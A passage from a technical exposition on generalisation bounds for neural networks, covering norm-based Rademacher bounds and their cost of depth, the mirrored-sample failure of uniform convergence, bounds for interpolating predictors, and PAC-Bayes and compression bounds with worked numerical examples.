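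Sharper constants would not help. Inception had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, images and training settings, so a bound that depends only on these must have the same value for both, and that value must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random-label run. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the effective class had been simple, the gap would have been small and random labels would have caused a high training error.

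The experiment shows that the complexity of the class does not give a useful bound on the excess error rate, but it does not show that the networks are far from the best in their class. Inception's test error of 14.25 per cent already limits its excess error rate to about 14 per cent, apart from sampling error in the test set, because no error rate is below zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tested weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights. It raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent, and Inception still fitted random labels with it, but Alexnet with weight decay did not. So a limit on the weights can prevent memorisation if it is tight enough for the network.

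### Peeling off one layer at a time

For linear filters, the complexity depended on the norm of the weight vector, not on the number of words. Norm-based bounds for neural networks likewise limit the size of the weights instead of their number.

Let relu(t) = max(0, t), the function that most of these networks apply between layers. In the first layer, each neuron computes w·x with absolute weights that sum to at most s. Each neuron in a later layer computes

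Σ_j w_j relu(g_j(x))

where the g_j are neurons in the layer before, and the absolute weights again sum to at most s. The number of neurons per layer is unlimited. Let F_k be the set of functions that a neuron in layer k can compute. The output of the network is a neuron in the last layer, D.

For given signs, the best neuron in layer k + 1 puts all its weight on the single neuron below that agrees or disagrees most strongly with the signs. Its average is therefore

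s · sup over g in F_k of |(1/n) Σ_i σ_i relu(g(x_i))|

This step removes the width from the bound, since a thousand neurons do no better than the best one. The absolute value is at most the sum of two suprema, one for the signs σ_i and one for −σ_i. Both are non-negative because the class contains the zero function, and they have the same expected value. Finally, relu has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the contraction lemma removes it. Together,

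Rad_n(F_{k+1}) ≤ 2s · Rad_n(F_k)

Repeating this for every layer gives

Rad_n(F_D) ≤ (2s)^(D−1) · Rad_n(F_1)

and F_1 is the ℓ1 ball of linear filters from earlier. The factor 2 comes from the absolute value and grows to 512 over ten layers.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to make the cost of depth much smaller. They peel off the layers inside an exponential, as in the proof for a finite list of filters. Let Z_k be the largest average of σ_i g(x_i) over g in F_k. The exponential of an absolute value is at most the sum of the exponentials for the two signs, and contraction also works inside the exponential, so for any λ > 0

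E exp(λ Z_{k+1}) ≤ 2 E exp(λ s Z_k)

The factor 2 now stands outside the exponential. After D − 1 steps it has become 2^(D−1), but taking the logarithm turns it into (D − 1) ln 2. With d input features of size at most X∞, choosing the best λ gives

Rad_n(F_D) ≤ s^D X∞ √(2(D ln 2 + ln d)/n)

For s = 3, ten layers, 50,000 images, X∞ = 1 and d = 3,072, the first bound is about 565,000 and the second about 1,400.

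### The cost of depth

The product s^D remains, and it makes the bounds so large. Most published bounds use other norms, such as the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a layer. For inputs of length at most 1, they have the form of a product of layer norms divided by √n, times a factor for depth. In 2015 Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro obtained a depth factor of 2^D by peeling. In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used covering numbers and the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector. Their bound also uses a second norm, and if we measure that norm from zero, the depth factor is at least D^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues reduced the depth factor to √D.

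For ten layers, each with norm 3, and n = 50,000, the product of the norms is 3^10 = 59,049 and √n is about 224, so the ratio is about 264 before any depth factor. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the differences between the norms.

| Bound | Depth factor | Value for ten layers | Bound on the complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | 2^D | 1,024 | 270,000 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | D^(3/2) | 32 | 8,400 |
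| Golowich and colleagues | √D | 3.2 | 835 |
| No depth factor | 1 | 1 | 264 |

These numbers must be below 1 to be useful. *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a factor of D^(3/2) makes a bound trivial once the depth D reaches the order of n^(1/3), which is 37 layers here, even if all the norms are 1.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound with no depth factor, under an extra assumption that keeps the network from shrinking its inputs too much. A layer's Frobenius norm is close to its spectral norm only if the layer is nearly a rank-one matrix, which passes on a single number. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, some early layer must be nearly rank one. Everything after that layer is then approximately a function of one number, so the complexity depends only on the first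 few layers. Treating the layer as exactly rank one slows the rate from 1/√n to about n^(−1/4). With 50,000 examples, the depth-free bound therefore improves on the √D version only above roughly 220 layers, and it still contains the product of norms.

A better proof could not remove this product, because the class is that large. A ten-layer network with one neuron per layer, each multiplying by 3, can compute 3^10 relu(w·x) for any w of length 1. Since t = relu(t) − relu(−t), the functions relu(w·x) have at least half the complexity of the linear functions w·x. The ten-layer class therefore has complexity at least 93 for inputs of length 1. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same identity to prove a general lower bound.

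A large margin can compensate for large norms. If we bound the error rate with the ramp loss of width γ, the complexity term is 2 × 264/γ, which falls below 1 when γ exceeds 528. But few trained networks have margins near the limit set by their norms, because that would require every layer to stretch every image by the maximum amount. With γ = 1, we would need 14 billion images to bring the term below 1.

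A norm of 3 is not pessimistic. Before training, a layer connecting 512 neurons to 512 others has a spectral norm of about 2.8 and a Frobenius norm of about 32 under a common rule for random initial weights. With ten layers of norm 32, the ratio is about 5 trillion instead of 264.

### Depth without rescaling

If s = 1, the product disappears, and the bound from the exponential argument is 0.024 for ten layers and 0.056 for a hundred. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) studies these classes as function spaces. Any network without bias terms equals a member of the s = 1 class multiplied by a constant that is at most the network's path norm. The path norm is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products. It never exceeds the product of the layer norms used in the derivation, and it doesn't change if we double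 the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it.

They prove that, for ReLU networks with a single input number, the s = 1 class of any depth is contained in a fixed multiple of the class with one hidden layer. This is surprising because deep networks can produce rapidly oscillating functions with very few neurons. For example, consider the function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with slopes of ±1,024. No function in the s = 1 class has a slope above 1, so every network that computes the zigzag has a path norm of at least 1,024. Depth therefore produces the oscillation with few neurons only if the layers can multiply each other's scale.

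Residual networks control the scale in another way. Each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. In *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, Huang, Sun and Wu (2026) multiply each correction by T/D, where D is the number of layers and T is a constant, and prove a bound of order 1/√n whose leading term does not depend on D. If both weight matrices in a layer have norm at most b, the layer increases the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 1 + Tb²/D, so D layers increase it by a factor of at most exp(Tb²), however large D is. With T = 1, this factor is about 2.7 for b = 1 and about 8,100 for b = 3, so the bound is still exponential in the size of the weights.

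### Values for trained networks

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a norm-based bound on the error rates of two trained classifiers. For a convolutional network with a test error of 0.50 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bound was 3.14 × 10⁸ per cent. For ResNet18, a residual network with a test error of 5.84 per cent on CIFAR-10, it was 3.80 × 10²¹ per cent.

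The usual training loss helps make the bound large. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so continued training makes the weights larger. The bound keeps rising with the weights, even if the predictions no longer change.

Other methods do give useful numbers for the same two networks. Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model whose error rate they can bound well, and use separate unlabelled images to measure how often the two models disagree. The original network's error rate is at most the simpler model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Their best bounds were 1.79 per cent on MNIST and 17.36 per cent on CIFAR-10. In both cases they trained the simpler model on a random part of the data and used the rest to bound its error. These results therefore depend mainly on a hold-out set, as the choice between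 families did.

### Do norms predict which network generalises better?

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings, such as learning rate and width, and comparing more than 40 measures with the observed generalisation gaps. Bazinet and colleagues cite this study for the finding that norm-based measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation, in which case choosing the network with the better score would tend to select the one that generalises worse.

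Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm more closely. They trained ResNet-50, a larger residual network, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, changing one setting at a time.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm at small sample sizes | As the sample grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
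| Adam, 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | goes up and down |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error hardly differed among the three. A second experiment tracked the path norm during training. With stochastic gradient descent, the network fitted all its training images after about 27 epochs (passes through the data), and the norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, this took about 114 epochs, and the norm kept rising afterwards. A third experiment randomised a growing share of the labels of 10,000 images. More random labels always make the task harder, but changing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as their share grew.

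This is partly because many networks rescale the numbers inside them after each layer. If we multiply the weights of such a layer by ten, the rescaling cancels the change and the predictions stay the same, but a norm of these weights becomes ten times larger. Zhang and Louis prove that two training procedures can produce the same predictor at every step while their weights grow at very different rates.

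A norm-based bound can still be valid when it is far above the error rate, as a bound of a million is for a network with an error rate of 5 per cent. But if the bound changes by a factor of a million while the error rate stays the same, the norm cannot explain the error rate.

In 2024 Gastpar and colleagues published a more general argument, which covers every bound computed from only the training sample and the trained network. Suppose a network can fit any labels, and a separate coin toss, made once, fixes the true label of each possible image. The trained network is wrong on about half of all new images, so a valid bound must usually be at least one half. Now suppose instead that the true labels are the ones this trained network outputs. The same training sample is just as likely as before, and the same algorithm returns the same network, which is now right about every image. The bound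 is still at least one half, so it is very loose. A bound can avoid this only by using some knowledge of the training algorithm or the distribution. Even then, as Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019, uniform convergence can fail for the networks that training reaches.

### Measuring weights from their starting point

Training often moves the weights of a wide network only a short distance from their random initial values. Those values do not depend on the data, so we can define the class as a ball around them, as with the ball around last year's spam filter.

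Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. Let w_j be the input weights of neuron j, w_j⁰ their initial values, and v_j the neuron's output weight. Their measure is a path norm of the change:

κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖

Earlier bounds used the product of two Frobenius norms, one for all output weights and one for the whole change in the input weights, and some also grew with the square root of the width. Suppose a network has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 neurons with output weights of 1/512 each, and training changes the input weights of only one neuron, moving them by a distance of 1. Then κ is 1/512, while the product of the Frobenius norms is 1.

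Lei and Xie sort the neurons into bands according to how far they have moved from their initial weights, with each band reaching twice as far as the one before. Within a band the distances agree up to a factor of two, so the complexity is easy to bound, and combining the bands increases the bound by only a logarithmic factor. They use bands because the change relu(w_j·x) − relu(w_j⁰·x) does not scale in proportion to the distance moved, so the proof cannot divide each neuron by the length of its weight vector, as earlier proofs for ReLU networks do. A second term in the bound covers the random initial features, because training can still change how they are combined. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives an earlier bound of this type that does not depend on the width but requires a smooth activation function, which excludes relu.

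Lei and Xie computed their bound, with all its constants, on two tasks:

- telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images, with up to 2¹⁸ neurons;
- telling airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 2¹⁷ neurons.

The largest network had about 270 million weights. The new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, and none of the earlier bounds compared with it did.

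This is the clearest success so far for a Rademacher bound on a heavily overparameterised network, but it is a modest one. The bound limits only the generalisation gap, for a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound on the test loss must also include the training loss. Training stopped when the training error fell below 10 per cent or the network reached the epoch limit. The two categories are about equal in size, so guessing gives an error rate of about 0.5, and a bound on the error rate must be below that to show that the network has learned anything. The tasks are also easy, and the networks have only one hidden layer.

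### Deep networks trained by gradient descent

For deep networks, theorists have made progress on how the bounds grow, but the constants and assumptions put them out of reach of practical networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, study very wide networks whose weights stay near their initial values throughout training. Close to that point, the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights, so the network behaves much like a linear filter on a fixed set of features. They assume that such a filter can separate the two classes with some margin, here called γ. Gradient descent then has an excess risk of order

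D⁶/(nγ²)

up to logarithmic factors. This is a fast rate, and it matches the best rate for linear classifiers with a margin except for the factor D⁶. An earlier bound for deep networks with smooth activation functions had a factor exponential in D.

Li and colleagues improve the bound by computing Rademacher complexity only for the smaller class of networks that gradient descent can reach from its starting point. In the worst case, ten layers of norm 3 can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of 59,049. Li and colleagues show that ReLU networks with D layers and weights near their initial values stretch it by a factor of at most about D², or 100 for ten layers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

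Ignoring constants again, the bound for ten layers, γ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples is 10⁶/(50,000 × 0.01) = 2,000, more than the 835 in the depth table. It falls below 1 only with more than 100 million examples. The theorem also requires a width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸, which here is 10²⁴ neurons per layer. With two layers, the bound on excess risk would be about 0.13, but each layer would still need trillions of neurons.

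### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole sequence. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the average is never longer than the longest vector in it, however many tokens there are.

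Bounds for transformers need not grow much with the sequence length. According to *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), a Rademacher bound from 2022 for networks with several attention layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Trauger and Tewari later removed this dependence by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) notes that their result covers a single layer. A 2026 bound by Mwigo and Dasgupta covers shallow transformers whose weights stay close to their initial values during training. Other work from 2026 combines covering numbers with the offset Rademacher complexity to obtain fast rates for transformers.

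Depth also makes the 2022 bound large, because the bound multiplies together a factor for each layer that describes how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. If each factor were 3 in a 32-layer transformer, the product would be about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, it would fall below 1 only with more than 3 × 10³⁰ independent training sequences.

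## Can a smaller, data-dependent class repair the bound?

The bounds for a large network cover every function the network can represent within some limit on its weights, including functions that fit random labels. Training on real data reaches only a small part of this class, so it seems natural to compute the complexity of that part alone.

The trouble is that the part depends on the sample, and symmetrisation fails for a class chosen after seeing the data. There are two ways around this:

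- fix, before drawing the sample, a class that contains the trained predictor with high probability;
- let the class depend on the sample, and add something to the bound to pay for the dependence.

If the class is chosen before seeing the data, the original proof still works. The failure probability rises only by the chance that the trained predictor falls outside the class.

### A classifier that fails on the mirrored sample

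Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, asked how much a class fixed beforehand can achieve. They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST with one image per step. As the sample size n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting point on larger samples. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

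They then proved that, for some problems, no choice of class helps. In their linear example, each input has a few signal features x₁ and a very large number D of noise features x₂. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so x₁ always determines the label. The noise features are independent normal variables with variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32.

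The classifier is linear and starts with all weights at zero. Each training example adds y times its features to the weights, which is one gradient step that raises y f(x). The final weights are

w₁ = 2n u and w₂ = Σ_i y_i x₂,i

The signal part of the score is always w₁·x₁ = 4y. The noise part depends on whether the example was in the training set. For n = 1,000 and D = 100 million, the table shows the score multiplied by y, so a positive total means a correct answer.

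| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example (x₁, x₂) | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | about ±0.1 | about 4 |
| Mirrored training example (x₁, −x₂) | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no errors on the training data and almost none on fresh data, but it misclassifies every mirrored training example. A mirrored sample is exactly as likely as the original because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero.

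Suppose we choose any set of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let the class consist of the classifiers trained on these samples. Every class that contains the trained classifier with at least this probability includes a class built this way. A random sample and its mirror image both belong to the chosen set with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When they do, the class contains the classifier trained on the mirror image, which misclassifies every point in the original sample. Its empirical risk on that sample is therefore 1, although its risk is almost 0.

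The theorem states that for every ε > 0 and δ ≤ 1/4, if D is at least a constant times both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε), then:

- the trained classifier's generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ;
- every bound on the largest value of |R(f) − R̂(f)| over such a class is at least 1 − ε.

This holds even if we discard every classifier with an error rate above ε, for both the loss that counts mistakes and ramp losses of width at most 1.

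Nagarajan and Kolter also gave experimental evidence from a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. To build a bad sample, they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The trained network got all of these points wrong, even when there were about 65,000 of them, while its error on fresh data fell like 1/√n.

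### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns deviations in both directions. The large deviation in the example comes from a good classifier that performs badly on one sample. This is harmless, because to trust a low training error we need only know that no bad classifier performs well on the sample. If every member of the class has a risk of at most ε, then R(f) − R̂(f) cannot exceed ε, because the empirical risk is never negative. Nagarajan and Kolter remark that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but add that existing techniques do not give one.

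Rademacher complexity has this weakness because reversing all the random signs leaves it unchanged, so symmetrisation limits deviations in both directions at once. In the linear example, for any fixed class that contains the trained classifier 95 per cent of the time, the expected largest value of R̂(f) − R(f) is at least about 0.9. The complexity of the losses is therefore at least about 0.45, and the training-loss bound on the error rate is at least about 0.9, although the gap it is meant to limit, R(f) − R̂(f), can be close to 0.

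The theorem also does not rule out a useful bound for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale and has small fluctuations around the training points.

The theorem covers particular constructions, and the class in the linear example can consist entirely of accurate classifiers, but later accounts often state the result more broadly. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that it makes every uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. A LessWrong essay about the result makes an even broader claim in its title, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*.

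### A surrogate that remembers less

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained predictor f̂ with a surrogate Q that depends less closely on the sample:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(f̂)]

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket.

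One of their examples resembles the mirrored sample. Each input is a string of 2d bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are 1. Except when there is a tie, flipping every bit reverses the label. The trained classifier is wrong only when an input is the opposite of a training input and is not itself in the training set. With n training inputs, its error rate is at most n/2^(2d), but it fails on the sample of opposites, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before.

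The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and draws new ones at random each time it classifies something. This spreads the classifier's few errors over 2^k possible inputs for each training example, so the surrogate rarely fails on any one of them. It has the same average risk as the original. With 10,000 examples of 100 bits, the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is 0.14 for k = 20 and 0.00013 for k = 30.

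Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training labels exactly, including the noise in them, and the learner picks the shortest. A predictor with zero training loss is called an interpolating predictor. The surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the labels with the noise removed. The learner can't compute it because the noise is unknown, but the proof only needs it to exist. Uniform convergence applies to the surrogate, and a separate calculation bounds how much the noise adds to the risk.

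### Comparing only predictors with zero training loss

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, looked for a version of uniform convergence that covers the trained predictor. In their regression problem, a few signal features determine the label up to noise of variance σ², and a huge number of junk features, with total variance λ, carry no information about it.

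Suppose n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and λ = 100, and there are ten signal features, each with variance 1. In the limit of infinitely many junk features, the shortest interpolating vector behaves like a mildly regularised regression on the signal features alone. Its risk is about 1.001, compared with a lowest possible risk of 1. The vector fits the noise with the junk features, whose contributions average out on new examples.

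The squared length of this vector is about 100 and the inputs have an average squared length of 110, so the formula for linear predictors bounds the Rademacher complexity by √(100 × 110/10,000) = 1.05. This value does not shrink with more data, because the vector must grow longer to fit more noise. Multiplying by 2L makes the bound far too large to show that the risk is close to 1. A tighter analysis cannot help. Zhou and colleagues prove that, over all vectors no longer than the interpolating one, the expected largest gap between training loss and risk grows without limit.

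A class tailored to the algorithm also fails. Suppose there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise. If we reverse the signs of all junk features in the sample and train again, the new predictor gives −y_i on the original example i. Its average squared error on the original sample is therefore 4σ², while its risk is σ². Any class fixed in advance that contains the trained predictor with high probability therefore has a two-sided deviation of at least 3σ².

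Zhou and colleagues then restrict the supremum to short vectors with zero training loss. In the same setting, the largest risk among interpolating vectors at most α times as long as the shortest one approaches α²σ². An interpolating vector 10 per cent longer than the shortest one therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Both restrictions are needed, since some short vectors have a large gap and some interpolating vectors predict badly.

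Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to linear regression with normally distributed inputs of any covariance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vector w with zero training loss and length at most W satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · W² E‖x‖²/n

where γ is at most of order (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/4). W must be at least the length of the true weight vector. Apart from γ, the right side is the square of the usual formula for the complexity of linear predictors, with no factor 2 and no Lipschitz constant. In the example it is 1.05² = 1.10. A sharper version sets aside a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, which brings this down to about 1.0 before the error factor.

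The constants matter because a bound of 2σ² would not show that the predictor is nearly optimal. An older result for general distributions has the same form, but with a factor of up to 200,000 (ln n)³. The constant in Koehler and colleagues' error factor is at most 66. If it were 66, their main theorem would need about 13,000 examples to apply at δ = 0.05. Their proof depends on normal inputs, and they leave other distributions open.

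### Bounds that see only the predictor

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) shows that some knowledge of the distribution is necessary. It considers bounds on the excess risk over the best of all predictors, where the bound depends only on the trained predictor, the sample size n and the failure probability δ. The bound must hold for every distribution of a certain scale, and it must not get much worse when the sample grows by a factor of up to two. For every such bound, there are distributions with normal inputs on which the shortest interpolating vector has excess risk at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

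The proof replaces the distribution of inputs with a finite population, as Müller and colleagues did for lower bounds on the best-in-class risk. It draws a constant multiple of n inputs from the normal distribution and treats them as the only possible inputs. The shortest interpolating vector does badly on this population because a constant share of the inputs appear exactly once in the training sample. On each of these, it predicts the noisy training label, so its expected loss is twice the noise variance.

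After we merge repeated inputs by averaging their labels, a sample from the finite population looks just like a sample from a distribution with normal inputs. The training algorithm returns the same vector in both cases. A bound that holds for the finite population must be large for this vector, so it is also large for the distribution with normal inputs, where the vector predicts well.

The result does not contradict the bound for interpolating vectors. Koehler and colleagues point out that their bound depends on the training loss, which the excluded bounds cannot use. Their bound also assumes normally distributed inputs, so it does not apply to the finite population.

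### Classes that depend on the sample

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, let the class depend on both the real sample and the ghost sample. For each i, choose either the real example z_i or the ghost example z'_i, and train on the resulting n examples. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose, and the class contains every predictor that training returns for one of them. Swapping z_i with z'_i does not change this class, so symmetrisation still works. For losses of range B,

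E[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] ≤ 2 E Rad(class, real sample)

where the right side is the empirical complexity of the losses. A version that holds with probability 1 − δ has 4 times the largest possible complexity instead, plus B√(8 ln(2/δ)/n). McDiarmid's inequality cannot turn the average into a high-probability bound here, because replacing one example may change the trained predictor completely.

This complexity avoids the problem of the mirrored sample because its class contains classifiers trained on mixtures of two independent samples, and none trained on a mirrored one. With n = 1,000 and D = 100 million, every classifier in the class gets more than 99 per cent of the real sample right. The bound on the expected gap is then at most 0.02, compared with about 0.9 for a class fixed beforehand.

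Computing the complexity directly would take 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, or about a million for 20 examples, so we need a theoretical upper limit. Sachs and colleagues derive one for stochastic gradient descent when the loss curves upwards in every direction, with curvature between α and β. With a step size of 1/β, each step then multiplies the distance between any two weight vectors by at most √(1 − α/β). Suppose that α/β = 0.1, the loss has range 1 and the weights lie in a region of diameter 1. With 10,000 examples, the last 188 steps determine the final weights up to a distance of 1/20,000. The class therefore behaves like a list of 2^188 predictors, whatever the number of weights. The resulting bound on the gap, at δ = 0.05, is 0.51 with 10,000 examples and 0.06 with a million. But the training loss of a neural network does not curve upwards everywhere, so this theorem does not apply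 to it.

These bounds also cover algorithms whose output depends on only k of the training examples, such as a support vector machine, which depends only on its support vectors. With k = 10 and 10,000 training examples, the bound on the expected gap is 0.13.

Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover all the weight vectors a training run visits. Most of them contain a complexity term for this set and a term for how strongly the set depends on the sample. For example, suppose we fix a prior distribution P over sets of predictors before seeing the data, and training then produces a distribution Q over sets. A theorem by Dupuis and colleagues from 2024 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P. With the best setting of a free parameter, it adds

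3B√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

to the usual 2·Rad. With 50,000 examples, a loss range of 1 and a divergence of 1,000, this is 0.30. If the training run always produces one particular set, and the prior gave that set probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). This is the same price that we paid earlier for a single predictor with weight P(h).

Leroux and colleagues note that nobody can compute such dependence terms for the usual ways of training deep networks. In 2026, Tuci and colleagues replaced these terms with a stability assumption: changing one training example changes the losses along the training run by at most β_n on average. The bound then shrinks like the cube root of β_n. If β_n is 1/n, the cube root is 0.027 at 50,000 examples, compared with 0.0045 for 1/√n, and the bound also multiplies it by a complexity factor. The result holds only on average over samples.

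### Complexity of a single update

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, define an "algorithmically adjusted" Rademacher complexity for optimisers such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They hold the current weights fixed and consider the set U of updates that the optimiser could make from the next batch of b examples. Let ξ_i be the gradient of the loss on example i minus the average gradient. The complexity is

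E sup over u in U of |(1/b) Σ_i σ_i ξ_i·u|

Their first theorem shows that the expected largest error over all updates in U, when the gradient is estimated on a batch, is at most twice this number. If |ξ_i·u| never exceeds M, a version that holds with probability 1 − δ adds M√(2 ln(1/δ)/b). A second theorem assumes a limit on the curvature of the loss and gives a lower bound on how much one update reduces the loss.

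Despite the name, this does not bound the generalisation gap. The theorems assume fresh examples in each batch. If training reuses a fixed data set, the loss in the theorems is the average over that set, so they describe progress on the training loss only.

In a regression problem with three weights, Rana and colleagues computed the complexity exactly over 1,024 paired runs. The optimiser with lower average complexity also had lower average loss at 86.5 to 98.4 per cent of steps, depending on the setting. But they had picked the six settings from preliminary runs in which the two rankings agreed late in training. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, using an estimated complexity penalty to choose between Adam and stochastic gradient descent every ten steps. After 100 updates the loss was 1.087 nats per token, compared with 1.167 for Adam alone and 1.294 for stochastic gradient descent alone.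 They give no uncertainty intervals for this experiment.

### Bounds that give usable numbers

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. We fix a prior distribution P over weights before seeing the data. With the best setting of a free parameter, the average risk under Q exceeds the average training loss by at most

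B√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

Suppose P and Q are normal distributions centred on the initial and trained weights respectively, both with standard deviation s in every direction. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s². If training moved the weights by a distance of 10 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the bound adds 0.22 for a loss of range 1. A larger s reduces the divergence, but this helps only if the network still works with that much noise in every weight.

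Compression bounds give each predictor a weight P(h) according to the length of its description. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images are far too few for a network of 600 million 16-bit weights, because the bound on the error rate adds about 53 to the training error. If we could compress the network to 100 kilobytes, the bound would add 0.48.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) describes how these methods were extended to larger models. Dziugaite and Roy obtained useful PAC-Bayes bounds for small randomised networks in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues used compression in 2019. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues derived bounds for language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, through compression, fine-tuning and storing weights with fewer bits. All of these bounds apply to a modified version of the model, and the original may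 behave differently.

A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bits each takes 140 billion bits to describe. With two trillion independent examples and a loss of range 1, the bound would add only 0.16 to the training loss, which is small enough to be informative for a language model. But the tokens in a text are not independent. We can instead use Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data. The resulting bound applies to the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts that occur in the training text, and not to the loss on new documents.

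Than and Phan offer their own bound for unmodified networks and compute it for 30 networks trained on ImageNet. For a large network with a validation error of 0.20, the bound is 0.30. However, this bound cannot be valid as stated. It allows the network to depend on the training data in any way, but it uses the network only through its training loss and the range of that loss. A learner that gives the right answer on the training images and a wrong answer on all others has a training error of 0 and a true error rate of 1, but with enough training images its bound is well below 1. The proof probably goes wrong by treating the trained network as fixed while averaging over samples.

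A test set gives a tighter bound with less effort. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any network chosen without using the test images. With 50,000 test images, δ = 0.05 and a test error of 0.20, the true error rate is at most 0.2055. For the bound to hold for all 30 networks at once, the limit rises to 0.208. But a test set does not show why the error is low.

### From one model's gap to the best in the class

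Most of these methods bound the generalisation gap of one model or a distribution over models. The proof of the best-in-class guarantee needs no more than that, because uniform convergence served only to bound the gap of the trained predictor. Suppose that R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + g with probability at least 1 − δ/2 for the trained predictor f. Let ε_opt be its optimisation error, the amount by which its training loss exceeds the lowest training loss in the class. Hoeffding's inequality covers the sampling error of f*, so with probability at least 1 − δ

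R(f) − inf R ≤ g + ε_opt + B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

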